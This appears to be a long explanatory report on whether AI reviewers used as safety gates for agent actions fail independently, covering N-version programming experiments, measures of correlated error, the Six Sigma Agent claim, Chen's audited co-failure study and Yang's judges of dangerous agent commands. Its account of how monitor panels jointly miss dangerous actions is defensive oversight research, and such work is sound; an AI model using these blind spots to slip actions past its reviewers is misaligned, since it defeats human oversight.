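The covariance measures whether the same cases are hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, so two reviewers can in theory do better than independent ones.

Suppose two reviewers each find 10% of bad outputs hard, and each errs on 82% of its hard cases and 2% of the rest, but no output is hard for both. Each still errs on 10% of bad outputs overall. Both err on the same output in 0.36% of cases, compared with 1% if their errors were independent and 6.8% if they found the same cases hard. With three such reviewers, all three err on about 0.01% of bad outputs, a tenth of the rate under independence.

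In the replica example, a reviewer that reads network traffic could miss a long query that sends no data while it runs, but a reviewer that reads the database's list of open transactions would see it. The second reviewer could miss a program that is connected but between transactions, whose traffic the first would see. This pair is more useful than two reviewers who are each slightly more accurate but struggle with the same deletions. Ideally, the two reviewers would have no hard cases in common, but using different methods doesn't guarantee this.

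### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Engineers were using separately written programs in safety systems before anyone had properly tested whether such programs failed independently. In the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed for too long. On Swedish railways, signals turned red if two programs gave different results. Both systems in effect required unanimity and fell back to a safe state without it.

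Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to read radar points, check 15 conditions (many of them geometrical), and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Twenty-seven programs passed the 200 random tests required to enter the experiment.

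The researchers then ran every program on the same one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. The count of 1,255 is about 100 standard deviations above the expected number, so the chance of it arising from independent failures is negligible.

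The programmers had not copied one another, and Knight and Leveson found that the shared faults in their preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. That oversight caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed in all 37 of those cases. The programmers also gave strikingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

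This fits Eckhardt and Lee's account, though the experiment doesn't show that varying difficulty is the cause. The calculation of 126 assumes that a program is equally likely to fail on every input, an assumption Eckhardt and Lee's model drops. Knight and Leveson offer varying difficulty as one hypothesis. Another is that compilers and tests catch individual slips but miss common misconceptions. If something similar happens with AI reviewers, careful testing could lower each reviewer's error rate while raising the proportion of remaining errors that are shared.

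### The dispute over the result

Supporters of N-version programming objected to the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their work had been described inaccurately. The original paper had already addressed several likely objections. The programmers were students, and most had less than a year of outside experience. But the most experienced real-time programmer among them, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also wrote a program with several shared faults. The programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, and Knight and Leveson accept that their result concerns small components and might not extend to other applications.

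They concluded that an N-version system may be less reliable than it would be if its versions failed independently, but that using more versions might make up for this, so they did not reject the whole method. Their experiment addresses whether failures are independent but doesn't settle whether voting is worth the money.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) examined both questions in AI systems, reusing the original specification with 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. In one million new tests, at least two programs failed on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Twenty-one programs failed at least once, and in 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these programs, both failed on exactly the same inputs.

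Most of these programs made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they measured the circle that passes through all three, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared across programming languages and tools, so choosing versions for variety in either might not have prevented it. Ron and colleagues also found an ambiguity in how the specification treats angles, although Knight and Leveson had believed that none of the shared faults in their experiment came from the specification.

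Voting was still useful. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and counted how often a majority failed. The average fell from 387 failures per million for a single program to 131 for a group. But more than half of the single-program failures came from one bad program, and the other 47 averaged about 173 per million. Much of the improvement therefore came from outvoting that program. This is useful because an operator may not know in advance which program is bad, but voting helps much less against mistakes that many programs share.

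Shared failures also appeared in a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026). Twelve language models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and examined where the rest went wrong. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, 71.8% did.

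The researchers then compared the benefit of voting with the benefit expected if programs failed independently. Reliability, the share of programs or voting groups that pass every test for a problem, rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. That was about 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and the figure fell below 30% when all the programs in a group came from one model. The best pairing of two models reached 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 of the strongest model alone, so adding weaker voters to a strong one can waste money.

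These percentages depend on a baseline that treats all tests of a given kind as equally hard, so some of the excess could reflect difficult tests rather than a common flaw in the programs' reasoning. Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and separated ordinary tests from edge cases to reduce it. When the majority is wrong, voting gives the wrong answer whatever the cause. The researchers also did not test the largest frontier models.

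Their manual inspection also showed that programs with the same fault can fail in different patterns. In one task, which depended on how values were arranged in a grid, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most had the same fault, which was that they relied on totals such as the size of the grid and ignored the layout. Two reviewers that share such a fault could disagree on many test cases and look independent, then fail together on a case that exposes the fault in both.

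### A claim of 3.4 errors per million

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the software company Lyzr, shows how much a reliability claim can gain by assuming independence. It describes a system that divides a job into small steps and has several cheap language models do each step. The system then groups similar answers and picks one from the largest group. It votes on answers, whereas a gate approves or rejects one, but the arithmetic is the same. The name refers to a manufacturing standard of at most 3.4 defects per million opportunities.

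Patel and colleagues' main claim is that models which err on 5% of steps can reach the standard of 3.4 errors per million with 13 votes. They assume that the errors are independent and use the binomial formula given earlier, which yields about 0.12%, or 1,160 errors per million, for five voters. They list 3.4 per million for 13 voters among the results from three business uses: processing financial documents, routing customer requests and analysing contracts. But their appendix presents the same figure as a result of the formula, so it appears to be calculated rather than observed. The formula actually gives about 1 error per million for 13 voters, and 3.4 is the target itself.

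The paper also relaxes the assumption. Let p be each model's error rate, ρ the pairwise error correlation, and P the majority's error rate under independence. Patel and colleagues then give this limit:

error rate ≤ (1 − ρ) × P + ρ × p

In this common-cause model, all the AI models are right or wrong together on a share ρ of steps. The reported correlation between models from different families is about 0.08. If each model's error rate p is 5%, shared errors alone would affect 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.4% of steps, or 4,000 per million. That is about a twelfth of a single model's error rate, but more than a thousand times the claimed rate, and adding voters can't reduce it.

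The paper nevertheless states that the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 with 11 voters. A slip in the algebra produces one minus the tolerable correlation instead of the correlation itself. With 11 voters, the formula for independent errors gives 5.8 errors per million, so the system would miss the target even at zero correlation. With 13 voters, the largest tolerable correlation is about 0.00005.

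The limit isn't a reliable upper bound either, because it assumes a particular pattern of shared errors. In the example of easy and hard cases, the pairwise correlation is 0.64 and each reviewer errs 10% of the time. The limit for a majority of three would be 7.4%, but the true error rate is 9.3%. Eckhardt and Lee doubted in 1985 that a single correlation could capture how the chance of joint failure varies across inputs. An operator also needs the co-failure rate, the share of cases on which every reviewer is wrong.

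Patel and colleagues also assume that models which err tend to give different wrong answers, so the errors don't form a majority. This is plausible when the answer is a sum of money, since there are many ways to get a sum wrong. It doesn't hold for a gate where reviewers must approve or reject, because only one of those answers is wrong and any two reviewers who misjudge the same output will agree.

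To save money, the system starts with five votes and, under its stated threshold, collects more only if the most common answer gets less than 60% of them. If four or five models give the same wrong answer, the system accepts it without querying the other eight. Shared mistakes are therefore the least likely to trigger extra votes, because they look like strong agreement. Even if errors are independent, at least four of the five models err on about 30 steps per million, so the design depends on their wrong answers differing. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that consensus cannot correct an error that all the models share.

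Testing could in principle show whether a system achieves 3.4 errors per million, but supporting that claim with 95% confidence would take about 880,000 consecutive steps without an error. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently at the extremely low failure rates required of software on which lives depend. They also argue that the informal arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to take it as given.

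## How is independence between agents measured?

To measure independence, an engineer has every reviewer separately judge the same set of cases with known answers, and records which reviewers were wrong on each case. Several measures summarise that record, and a panel can look safe on one and dangerous on another. The engineer needs separate records for bad outputs and good ones.

### Agreement and correlation

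Suppose reviewers A and B each judge 1,000 proposed deletions, all of them unsafe.

| | B rejects (right) | B approves (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| A rejects (right) | 840 | 60 |
| A approves (wrong) | 60 | 40 |

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which two reviewers give the same verdict, here (840 + 40) / 1,000, or 88%. It shows how often a second reviewer would disagree, but not whether the two share mistakes, because accurate reviewers agree mostly by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right on 81% of cases by chance, compared with 25% for two models with 50% accuracy. Two independent reviewers that each err on 2% of cases would agree 96% of the time, which is more often than A and B do, even though A and B's errors are linked.

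Pairwise error correlation subtracts the overlap that chance would produce. If A errs at rate a and B at rate b, then

correlation = (P(both err) − a × b) / √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

A and B err together on 4% of cases, where independence would give 1%, so the correlation between their errors is 0.03 / 0.09, or 0.33. B errs on 40% of the cases that A gets wrong, compared with 10% of all cases. A related measure, error consistency, uses how often the two reviewers are both right or both wrong. It divides the excess of that rate over chance by the largest possible excess. For A and B that is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), again 0.33. The two measures are equal whenever both reviewers have the same error rate.

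Two reviewers' errors can have a low correlation even when one reviewer adds nothing to the other. Suppose A errs on 10% of cases and B on only 1%, and A is wrong every time B is. A never catches B's mistakes, yet the correlation is just 0.30, because unequal error rates keep it from reaching 1. Pooling good and bad outputs, by contrast, inflates the correlation. Suppose two reviewers each approve 10% of bad outputs, independently of each other, and never err on good ones. Their errors have a correlation of zero on the bad outputs, but 0.09 across a test set in which nine tenths of the outputs are good.

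### The same wrong answer

When reviewers choose among several answers, an engineer can also check how often they make the same mistake. Suppose A and B classify each replica as idle, busy, lagging or unreachable, and they make as many errors as before, with both wrong on 40 of the 1,000 cases. If they give the same wrong answer on 30 of those, their agreement when both are wrong is 30 / 40, or 75%. If they picked among the three wrong answers at random, they would match a third of the time.

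Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used this measure because it leaves out the questions that both models get right. The result has to be compared with the rate expected by chance, which depends on the number of answer options. On one leaderboard with four-option questions, pairs of models matched on average 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% by chance. On another, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42.3% of the time, but the chance rate was only 12.7%, so the lower figure does not indicate more independence.

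The score also leaves out how often both reviewers are wrong. A pair that is wrong together on only 3 cases in 1,000, but gives the same wrong answer each time, scores 100%. A and B score 75%, although they are far more dangerous. If reviewers can only approve or reject, the score is always 100%, because each case has only one possible wrong answer.

Goel and colleagues combine both kinds of information in a chance-adjusted similarity score, which they call CAPA. In its simplest form it uses each model's top answer:

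CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of cases with identical answers, so two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. With m options and accuracies p and s, chance agreement is p × s + (1 − p)(1 − s) / (m − 1). For A and B, which each have an accuracy of 0.9 with four options, that is 0.81 + 0.01 / 3, or 81.3%.

| Identical answers among the 40 shared errors | Agreement when both wrong | Error consistency | CAPA |
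|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 75% | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0% | 0.33 | 0.14 |

Error consistency is the same in every row because it counts only whether each agent was wrong. CAPA falls as the wrong answers diverge, but it stays above zero because A and B still tend to be wrong on the same cases. For a gate that only approves or rejects, this version of CAPA gives the same result as error consistency.

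The full version uses the probabilities that models assign to each option. Goel and colleagues give the example of two models that are almost undecided between two options, with one leaning 51 to 49 toward the first and the other leaning 51 to 49 toward the second. Comparing only their top answers counts this as complete disagreement, whereas the full version gives an observed agreement of about 50%. Using probabilities can mislead when a gate acts on each reviewer's top answer. Two copies of a model that is split evenly on every two-option case score zero, as if they were independent, even though a fixed rule for breaking ties would make them vote identically every time. Many commercial models also don't give users access to their probabilities.

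### Testing for shared wrong answers

The one-in-three baseline assumes that a model that errs is equally likely to choose any wrong option. But models favor some letters over others. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, shuffled the options of multiple-choice questions and found that two GPT-4.1 models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. If two models each put 70% of their wrong answers on the same letter, 20% on the same second letter and 10% on the same third, their wrong answers will match 54% of the time, even if they share no misconception.

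A label-permutation test accounts for each model's tendency to favor certain answers. The engineer takes the questions that both models got wrong and randomly shuffles each model's wrong answers among those questions. Repeating this many times shows how often the two models' answers match by chance. The p-value is the share of shuffles with at least as many matches as the real data.

Ding applied the test to GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

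| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% | 0.07 |

The first two results are hard to explain by habits alone. The third is inconclusive, and a test with only 12 questions could easily miss a real link. The shuffled rates were near one third, so the simpler baseline would have worked here, but nobody could know that before running the test.

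The test can detect a link without showing how much harm the link would do, and it can't distinguish a shared misconception from a faulty answer key. All four models missed six of the 46 questions. On one of these, the key listed B and every model answered D. Ding lists flawed questions among the possible explanations.

### Why pairs are not enough

The co-failure rate is K / N, where K is the number of cases on which every reviewer is wrong and N is the total number of cases. When every case is a bad output and the gate requires unanimous approval, the co-failure rate equals the gate's false approval rate. A gate with a looser rule passes those same outputs and possibly others, so its false approval rate is at least the co-failure rate.

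*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows by example that this rate cannot be calculated from pairwise correlations. The example has two panels, X and Y, of three reviewers each, and each panel has four equally likely patterns of error.

| Who is wrong | Panel X | Panel Y |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | never | 25% |
| Only A | 25% | never |
| Only B | 25% | never |
| Only C | 25% | never |
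| A and B | never | 25% |
| A and C | never | 25% |
| B and C | never | 25% |
| All three | 25% | never |

In both panels, every reviewer is wrong half the time. Any given pair is wrong together 25% of the time, which is exactly what independence predicts, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet the reviewers in panel X all err together on a quarter of cases, and those in panel Y never do. If these are bad outputs, the gate's false approval rate differs just as much:

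| Rule | Panel X | Independent reviewers | Panel Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 3-of-3 | 25% | 12.5% | 0% |

Panel Y performs perfectly under one rule and very badly under the other, so an operator needs to count the cases in which at least k reviewers are wrong, where k is the number who must agree for the gate to pass an output. The co-failure rate measures this only when the gate requires all reviewers to agree.

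Pairwise correlations also fail to determine the co-failure rate when reviewers are wrong less than half the time. If three reviewers each err on 10% of cases and every pair has zero correlation, all three can err together on anywhere from 0% to 1% of cases. If they were independent, the rate would be 0.1%. Pairwise data do set an upper limit, since three reviewers can't all err together more often than any two of them do. Chen doesn't claim credit for the underlying mathematics, which is a long-known fact about joint probabilities.

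### Effective votes

Engineers sometimes convert a correlation into a number of "effective votes":

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of reviewers and r the pairwise error correlation. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how much the average varies from case to case. If n scores each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, their average has variance σ² × (r + (1 − r) / n). Independent scores would give σ² / n. Setting the two equal and solving for the number of independent scores yields the formula. It suits a system in which reviewers give numerical risk scores and the software averages them.

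The chance that every reviewer errs is a different quantity, and estimating it from the number of effective votes can badly understate it. In the earlier example of a 2% common cause, each reviewer's false approval rate was 10% and r was about 0.18, so three reviewers amount to 2.2 effective votes. Treating those votes as independent gives a joint error rate of 0.1 to the power of 2.2, or about 0.6%, but the true rate is 2.05%. For a very large panel, the formula levels off at 5.4 effective votes, which would imply about 4 false approvals per million bad outputs, but the common cause keeps the true rate from falling below 20,000 per million.

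In panels X and Y, r is zero, so the formula gives both three full votes. Any safety estimate based on r alone has the same error, however carefully r is measured.

### Chen's study of 67 models

Chen set out to measure the co-failure rate directly. A June 2026 preprint reports results for 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from the most expensive then on sale to small open-weight ones. The models answered questions from several benchmarks, and software graded most of the answers.

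The motive was a limit on what combining models can achieve. A router sends each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, a vote takes the most popular answer, and a cascade asks a cheap model first and an expensive one if needed. All three return an answer that some model in the pool gave, so if every model is wrong, the returned answer is wrong too. Accuracy therefore can't exceed 1 − β, where β is the co-failure rate, and combining models can improve on the best single model's accuracy by at most that model's error rate minus β. A gate faces the same limit when every reviewer approves a bad output.

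On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 questions, or 5.2%. Chen compared this rate with the rate predicted from pairwise correlations, using a copula, a formula that joins separate error rates into one pattern of joint errors. In the simplest version, each model has a hidden score on each question, made up of a part common to all models and a part of its own, and it errs when the score falls below a threshold. The correlation between hidden scores, known as the tetrachoric correlation, averaged 0.78, which predicted that all the models would fail together on 2.1% of questions.

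Giving every pair of models its own correlation raised the predicted rate only to 2.3%. A Clayton copula, which makes extreme joint failures more likely, gave 2.6%, still half the observed rate. The gap between the predicted and observed rates grew with the number of models, from none for two models to a factor of 2.5 for all 67. Chen concluded that the models shared a failure that no pairwise statistic could represent.

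Such comparisons depend on which correlation is used. In the same data, the ordinary correlation between the models' right-or-wrong marks was only 0.53. An earlier version of Chen's analysis used that number in the hidden-score formula, which gave a prediction of 0.16% and made the observed rate look 32 times too high. Li and Hai's estimates for pairs of models, which average about 0.6 across families, also describe tendencies behind the votes, so they are not comparable with the 0.18 in the common-cause example.

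Other benchmarks seemed to confirm the finding. All the models tested failed on the same 5 of 63 competition programming problems. Each of 130 multiple-choice GPQA questions was answered correctly by at least one model, but when Chen removed the options and asked for a written answer, all the models failed on 10 of 79 questions. Chen argued that open-ended questions produce shared failures and that the multiple-choice format hides them.

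### The September audit

In September 2026, Chen's project page, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), withdrew the main result. An audit had traced all 17 MATH-500 failures to errors in the evaluation. In 16 cases, the grading was defective because no model's response could match reference answers such as "x=5" or "864 inches²". In the remaining case, a model's answer had been cut off. The corrected co-failure rate is zero.

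| MATH-500, 330 questions | June | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Every model wrong | 17 (5.2%) | 0 |
| Limit on accuracy, 1 − β | 94.8% | 100% |
| Best single model | 83.6% | 98.8% |
| Most that combining could add | 11.2 points | 1.2 points |

The best model's score rose by about 15 points. The 17 questions could account for only about a third of that rise, so evaluation errors had affected many other questions too.

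Most of the other shared failures disappeared as well.

| Benchmark | Every model wrong, June | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-Hard (harder mathematics) | 13 of 298 | none |
| Competition programming | 5 of 63 | none |
| GPQA, written answers | 10 of 79 | 0 of 54 |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | none |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 1 of 124 | 1 of 124 |

Every question from AIME, another mathematics competition, was also solved by at least one model. The only MMLU-Pro question that every model failed is a doubtful case, because raters who did not know the results judged it ambiguous. The written GPQA result depends somewhat on the grading rule. If all five AI judges must accept an answer for it to count as correct, every model fails on the same 4 of the 54 questions.

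The limit of 1 − β and the example of panels X and Y are mathematical, so they still hold. The claim that open-ended questions produce shared failures no longer has evidence to support it. The copula comparison did detect a common cause of errors across all the models, but that cause was the answer key. If no model can match a reference answer, all 67 are marked wrong on the same question, which produces the pattern expected from a common cause. As the project page now notes, this pattern can reveal a common cause without identifying it.

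Chen had taken precautions that many evaluations skip. The June study kept only programming problems on which a known correct solution passed the tests. However, some problems accept several different outputs, and the tests rejected valid ones. For the written GPQA answers, the five AI judges agreed closely with one another, but their agreement did not reveal that most of the failed questions could not be answered without the answer options.

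Faulty grading is common enough to expect. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* reports an error rate as high as 5% in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit of three physics benchmarks drawn from public sources, in which experts attributed 148 of 152 audited cases to errors in the benchmark or the grader and four to the models. Even a low rate of bad questions matters because genuine co-failures are rare, and nearly every reference answer that agents can't match adds a false one.

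Somebody therefore has to read every all-wrong case before the rate is relied on. They should check whether the reference answer is right, whether the grader would recognise a correct response, whether the question has only one answer, and whether any response was cut short. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), an AI judge called Jev confidently contradicted the reference label on 83 cases, and the median verdict of three language models matched Jev's on 82 of them. Either the judges share a serious blind spot or some of the labels are wrong, and only reading the cases can show which, so a count can't replace it.

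Reading only the all-wrong cases biases the co-failure rate, because corrections can lower it but never raise it. If the answer key contains the same mistake that every reviewer makes, the grader marks them all correct and the case never appears on the list, so it helps to also read a random sample of the cases that everyone apparently got right. It is safest to set the rules for discarding bad questions in advance, as Chen did before collecting the new written GPQA answers, because otherwise it is easy to discard the questions that make the panel look bad.

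### How many cases are enough

A clean test doesn't show that the co-failure rate is zero. If the true rate were 0.9%, a run of 330 cases would still contain no co-failure about 5% of the time. With zero failures in n cases, the 95% upper limit on the rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3 / n.

| Cases with no co-failure | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 54 | 5.4% |
| 130 | 2.3% |
| 330 | 0.9% |
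| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These limits are one-sided. Chen reports 3% for 130 clean cases because the preprint uses two-sided intervals, which are a little wider. If there is a single co-failure, ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 4,700 cases instead of 3,000. The one failure in 124 MMLU-Pro questions is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.8%.

So the audited MATH-500 result is consistent with a co-failure rate near 1%, even for 67 models. Three reviewers from that pool would all fail together at least as often, because adding models can only lower the co-failure rate or leave it unchanged. If the panel included the best model, which missed about four of the 330 questions, all three could have failed together on at most those four. A panel without it might have failed together more often, and the figure for the whole pool doesn't show how much more often.

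To set a limit on false approvals, a team needs all 3,000 cases to be bad outputs. If 5% of proposals are bad, the team would need about 60,000 ordinary proposals to find 3,000 bad ones, which would take more than eight years at 20 proposals a day. Teams can write or generate bad proposals instead, but 3,000 variations on 30 templates aren't 3,000 separate pieces of evidence. If all the reviewers can catch the 30 templates, they will probably catch the variations too, and the formula will give a limit that is far too low.

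### Cases that resemble the gate's work

The co-failure rate depends on the test cases as well as the panel. In the earlier example, 10% of bad outputs were hard cases, and all three reviewers erred together on 5.5% of all bad outputs. If only 1% of the test cases were hard, the same reviewers would all err on about 0.55%, and an operator who relied on that test would underestimate the risk tenfold.

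Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for the gate's own cases. Agents reviewing a database deletion must judge whether their evidence is true, which a mathematics benchmark doesn't test because each problem contains everything needed to solve it. A test that supplies only correct readings can't show how reviewers respond when the monitoring service wrongly reports no queries on a busy replica. The test set should therefore include past incidents and near misses, with the evidence exactly as the reviewers would have received it, including the false readings. It can still miss a fault that has never occurred, so an engineer may also trace how faults could reach the reviewers and calculate the structural cut, the smallest number of modelled upstream faults that could get an output passed.

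The task can also change how similar two models look. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found an error consistency of 0.78 between two large models from different families, Qwen and Gemma, the highest for any pair of different models in the study. Of the 124 claims that both got wrong, they gave the same wrong verdict on 115. That result matters for an operator building a fact-checking gate, but it is weak evidence of how the same pair would judge database deletions.

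An estimate of independence is also out of date once a reviewer changes. A provider can update a model without changing its name, and a new prompt, tool or data source can alter a reviewer's errors just as much. Ding's main data came from 53 people who ran GPT-4.1 models for a university course, and nobody recorded the exact versions they used. Ding later repeated one comparison with dated versions and found the same overconfidence, but could not determine which versions had produced the original results.

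Changing a reviewer invalidates every joint count that includes it, even if its own accuracy stays the same. Suppose reviewer B is wrong on 100 of the 1,000 unsafe deletions both before and after an update, but the number of errors it shares with A rises from 40 to 80. B's accuracy would be unchanged, but the false approval rate of a gate that requires both to approve would rise from 4% to 8%. If the team has stored the cases and every reviewer's verdict, it only needs to run the new version of B on the old cases and count again.

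## Do agents from different providers fail independently?

Models from different providers share many of their mistakes. An operator who wants independent reviewers for the replica deletion will probably start by picking models from three companies, but those reviewers will be less independent than they appear. Mixing providers is more helpful against problems confined to one company, such as an outage or a bad update.

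### Wrong answers across 350 models

Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in a study that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They used data from two leaderboards, one from HuggingFace, where 349 models answered 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm, where 71 models answered 14,042 questions. They also had 20 models score how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

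When two models on Helm were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. That is 27 points above chance out of a possible 67, or 0.40 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect matching), so the 60% figure does not mean an error correlation of 0.6. The same calculation gives 0.34 for HuggingFace.

Neither figure measures how often the models err together, so two models could give the same wrong answer on most of the questions they both miss and still have an error correlation of zero. The study did find that when both models were wrong, every pair on HuggingFace gave the same wrong answer more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm.

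Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate which features of a pair go with more matching.

| | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Two models of average accuracy, different companies | 40% | 60% |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

On Helm, when two strong models from different companies are both wrong, they give the same answer about 74% of the time, compared with 62% for two average models from the same company. On HuggingFace, which lists many adaptations of the same open models, company and architecture matter more. Goel and colleagues, using their own measure, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

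Strong models are still safer reviewers than weaker ones. Suppose two average models each err on 40% of questions and two strong ones on 10%, and that the models in each pair err on the same questions only by chance. The average pair gives the same wrong answer on about 9.6% of all questions, and the strong pair on about 0.7%. However, adding a second strong model helps less than its accuracy implies.

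Faulty answer keys could explain part of the trend. Suppose 3% of a test's questions have a wrong key. If two weak models each lose marks on 25% of questions, bad keys account for about an eighth of those. If two strong models each lose marks on only 6%, bad keys account for half, and the models will usually agree on those questions because both give the right answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some "wrong" answers may be closer to correct than others, and that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

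Some pairs of models behaved almost identically. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of Helm questions, and on 99.87% of those they gave the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. In practice, a gate with one reviewer from each company would be little better than a gate with only one of them.

Kim and colleagues also used the leaderboards to test each company's most accurate model as a judge, which marked another model's answer correct if it matched the judge's own. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company, because the judges and the models shared some of the same wrong answers. The proposing agent's provider therefore matters as well as the reviewers' providers, since a reviewer that would have made the proposer's mistake is likely to approve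 it.

### Scores and forecasts

For the résumé ratings, Kim and colleagues subtracted a human's score from each model's score and calculated the correlation between different models' differences. For typical models from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. Being from the same company added only 0.02, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, averaging 0.77, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

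Both numbers probably overstate how much the models' mistakes overlap. If the human scores a résumé two points too low, every model's score looks two points too high, and this shared error raises the correlation between the models. Chance does the same in forecasting. Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will be off by the same amount on every toss, a correlation of 1, though neither has made a mistake. Luck affects human forecasters too, so comparing the models with them is more informative than the 0.77 alone, but the human range comes from a different study with different questions.

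### Exam questions before and since

In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) compared the wrong answers of 37 models on MMLU-Pro, which has more than 12,000 questions, many with ten options. Every pair of models gave the same wrong answer more often than expected by chance. The least similar pair was about 3 standard deviations above chance, and the median pair about 13. Because these scores grow with the number of questions, they show that the models' errors are correlated, but not how strongly. Anthropic's models formed one cluster and Meta's Llama models another.

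All 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong, about 1.3% of the total. On seven of these, at least 36 models gave the same wrong answer. Bradley checked the seven and found that six had a wrong answer key or more than one correct option, so near-perfect agreement against the key was usually a sign of a bad question. Bradley considered such agreement exceptional. On most of the other questions, the models split among several wrong answers.

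Ding's July 2026 audit tested how far a team can trust an answer that a model gives repeatedly. Its main part used 265,000 samples from the GPT-4.1 family on GPQA and AIME. When GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to a GPQA question in at least 80% of samples, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Ding describes the smaller, added comparison with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions, whose counts appear in the previous section, as exploratory. The shared errors were confident ones, with GPT-4.1 repeating its shared wrong answers in about 85% of samples on average and the Claude models in about 78%. Inconsistent answers across samples are therefore not a reliable sign of a shared mistake. But the counts were small, and Ding could not control the Claude models' sampling settings.

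### Judging commands and code

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, had language models judge 1,119 written agent actions, 560 of which a gate should block. This task is much closer to approving an agent's actions than answering exam questions is. Three judges were Claude models, one was GPT-5.5, and a DeepSeek model judged two of the three collections of cases. Each judge could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a human.

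Claude Haiku and Claude Opus each let through 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, both would let through 1.1%, but the actual figure was 5.2%, or 29 of 560. Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers. When two judges have the same miss rate p and miss a share P together, the number is

ln P / ln p

Haiku and Opus together are equivalent to about 1.3 independent judges, so the second judge added roughly a third of what an independent one would. This calculation starts from the observed joint failures, so it can't leave them out as the "effective votes" formula can.

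Pairs of judges from different companies did little better than pairs from the same company. Pairing the DeepSeek judge with each of the other four was worth 1.3 to 1.4 layers, compared with 1.2 to 1.3 for two Claude models. Among pairs with reliable records of which model had answered, Yang reports no advantage from mixing companies.

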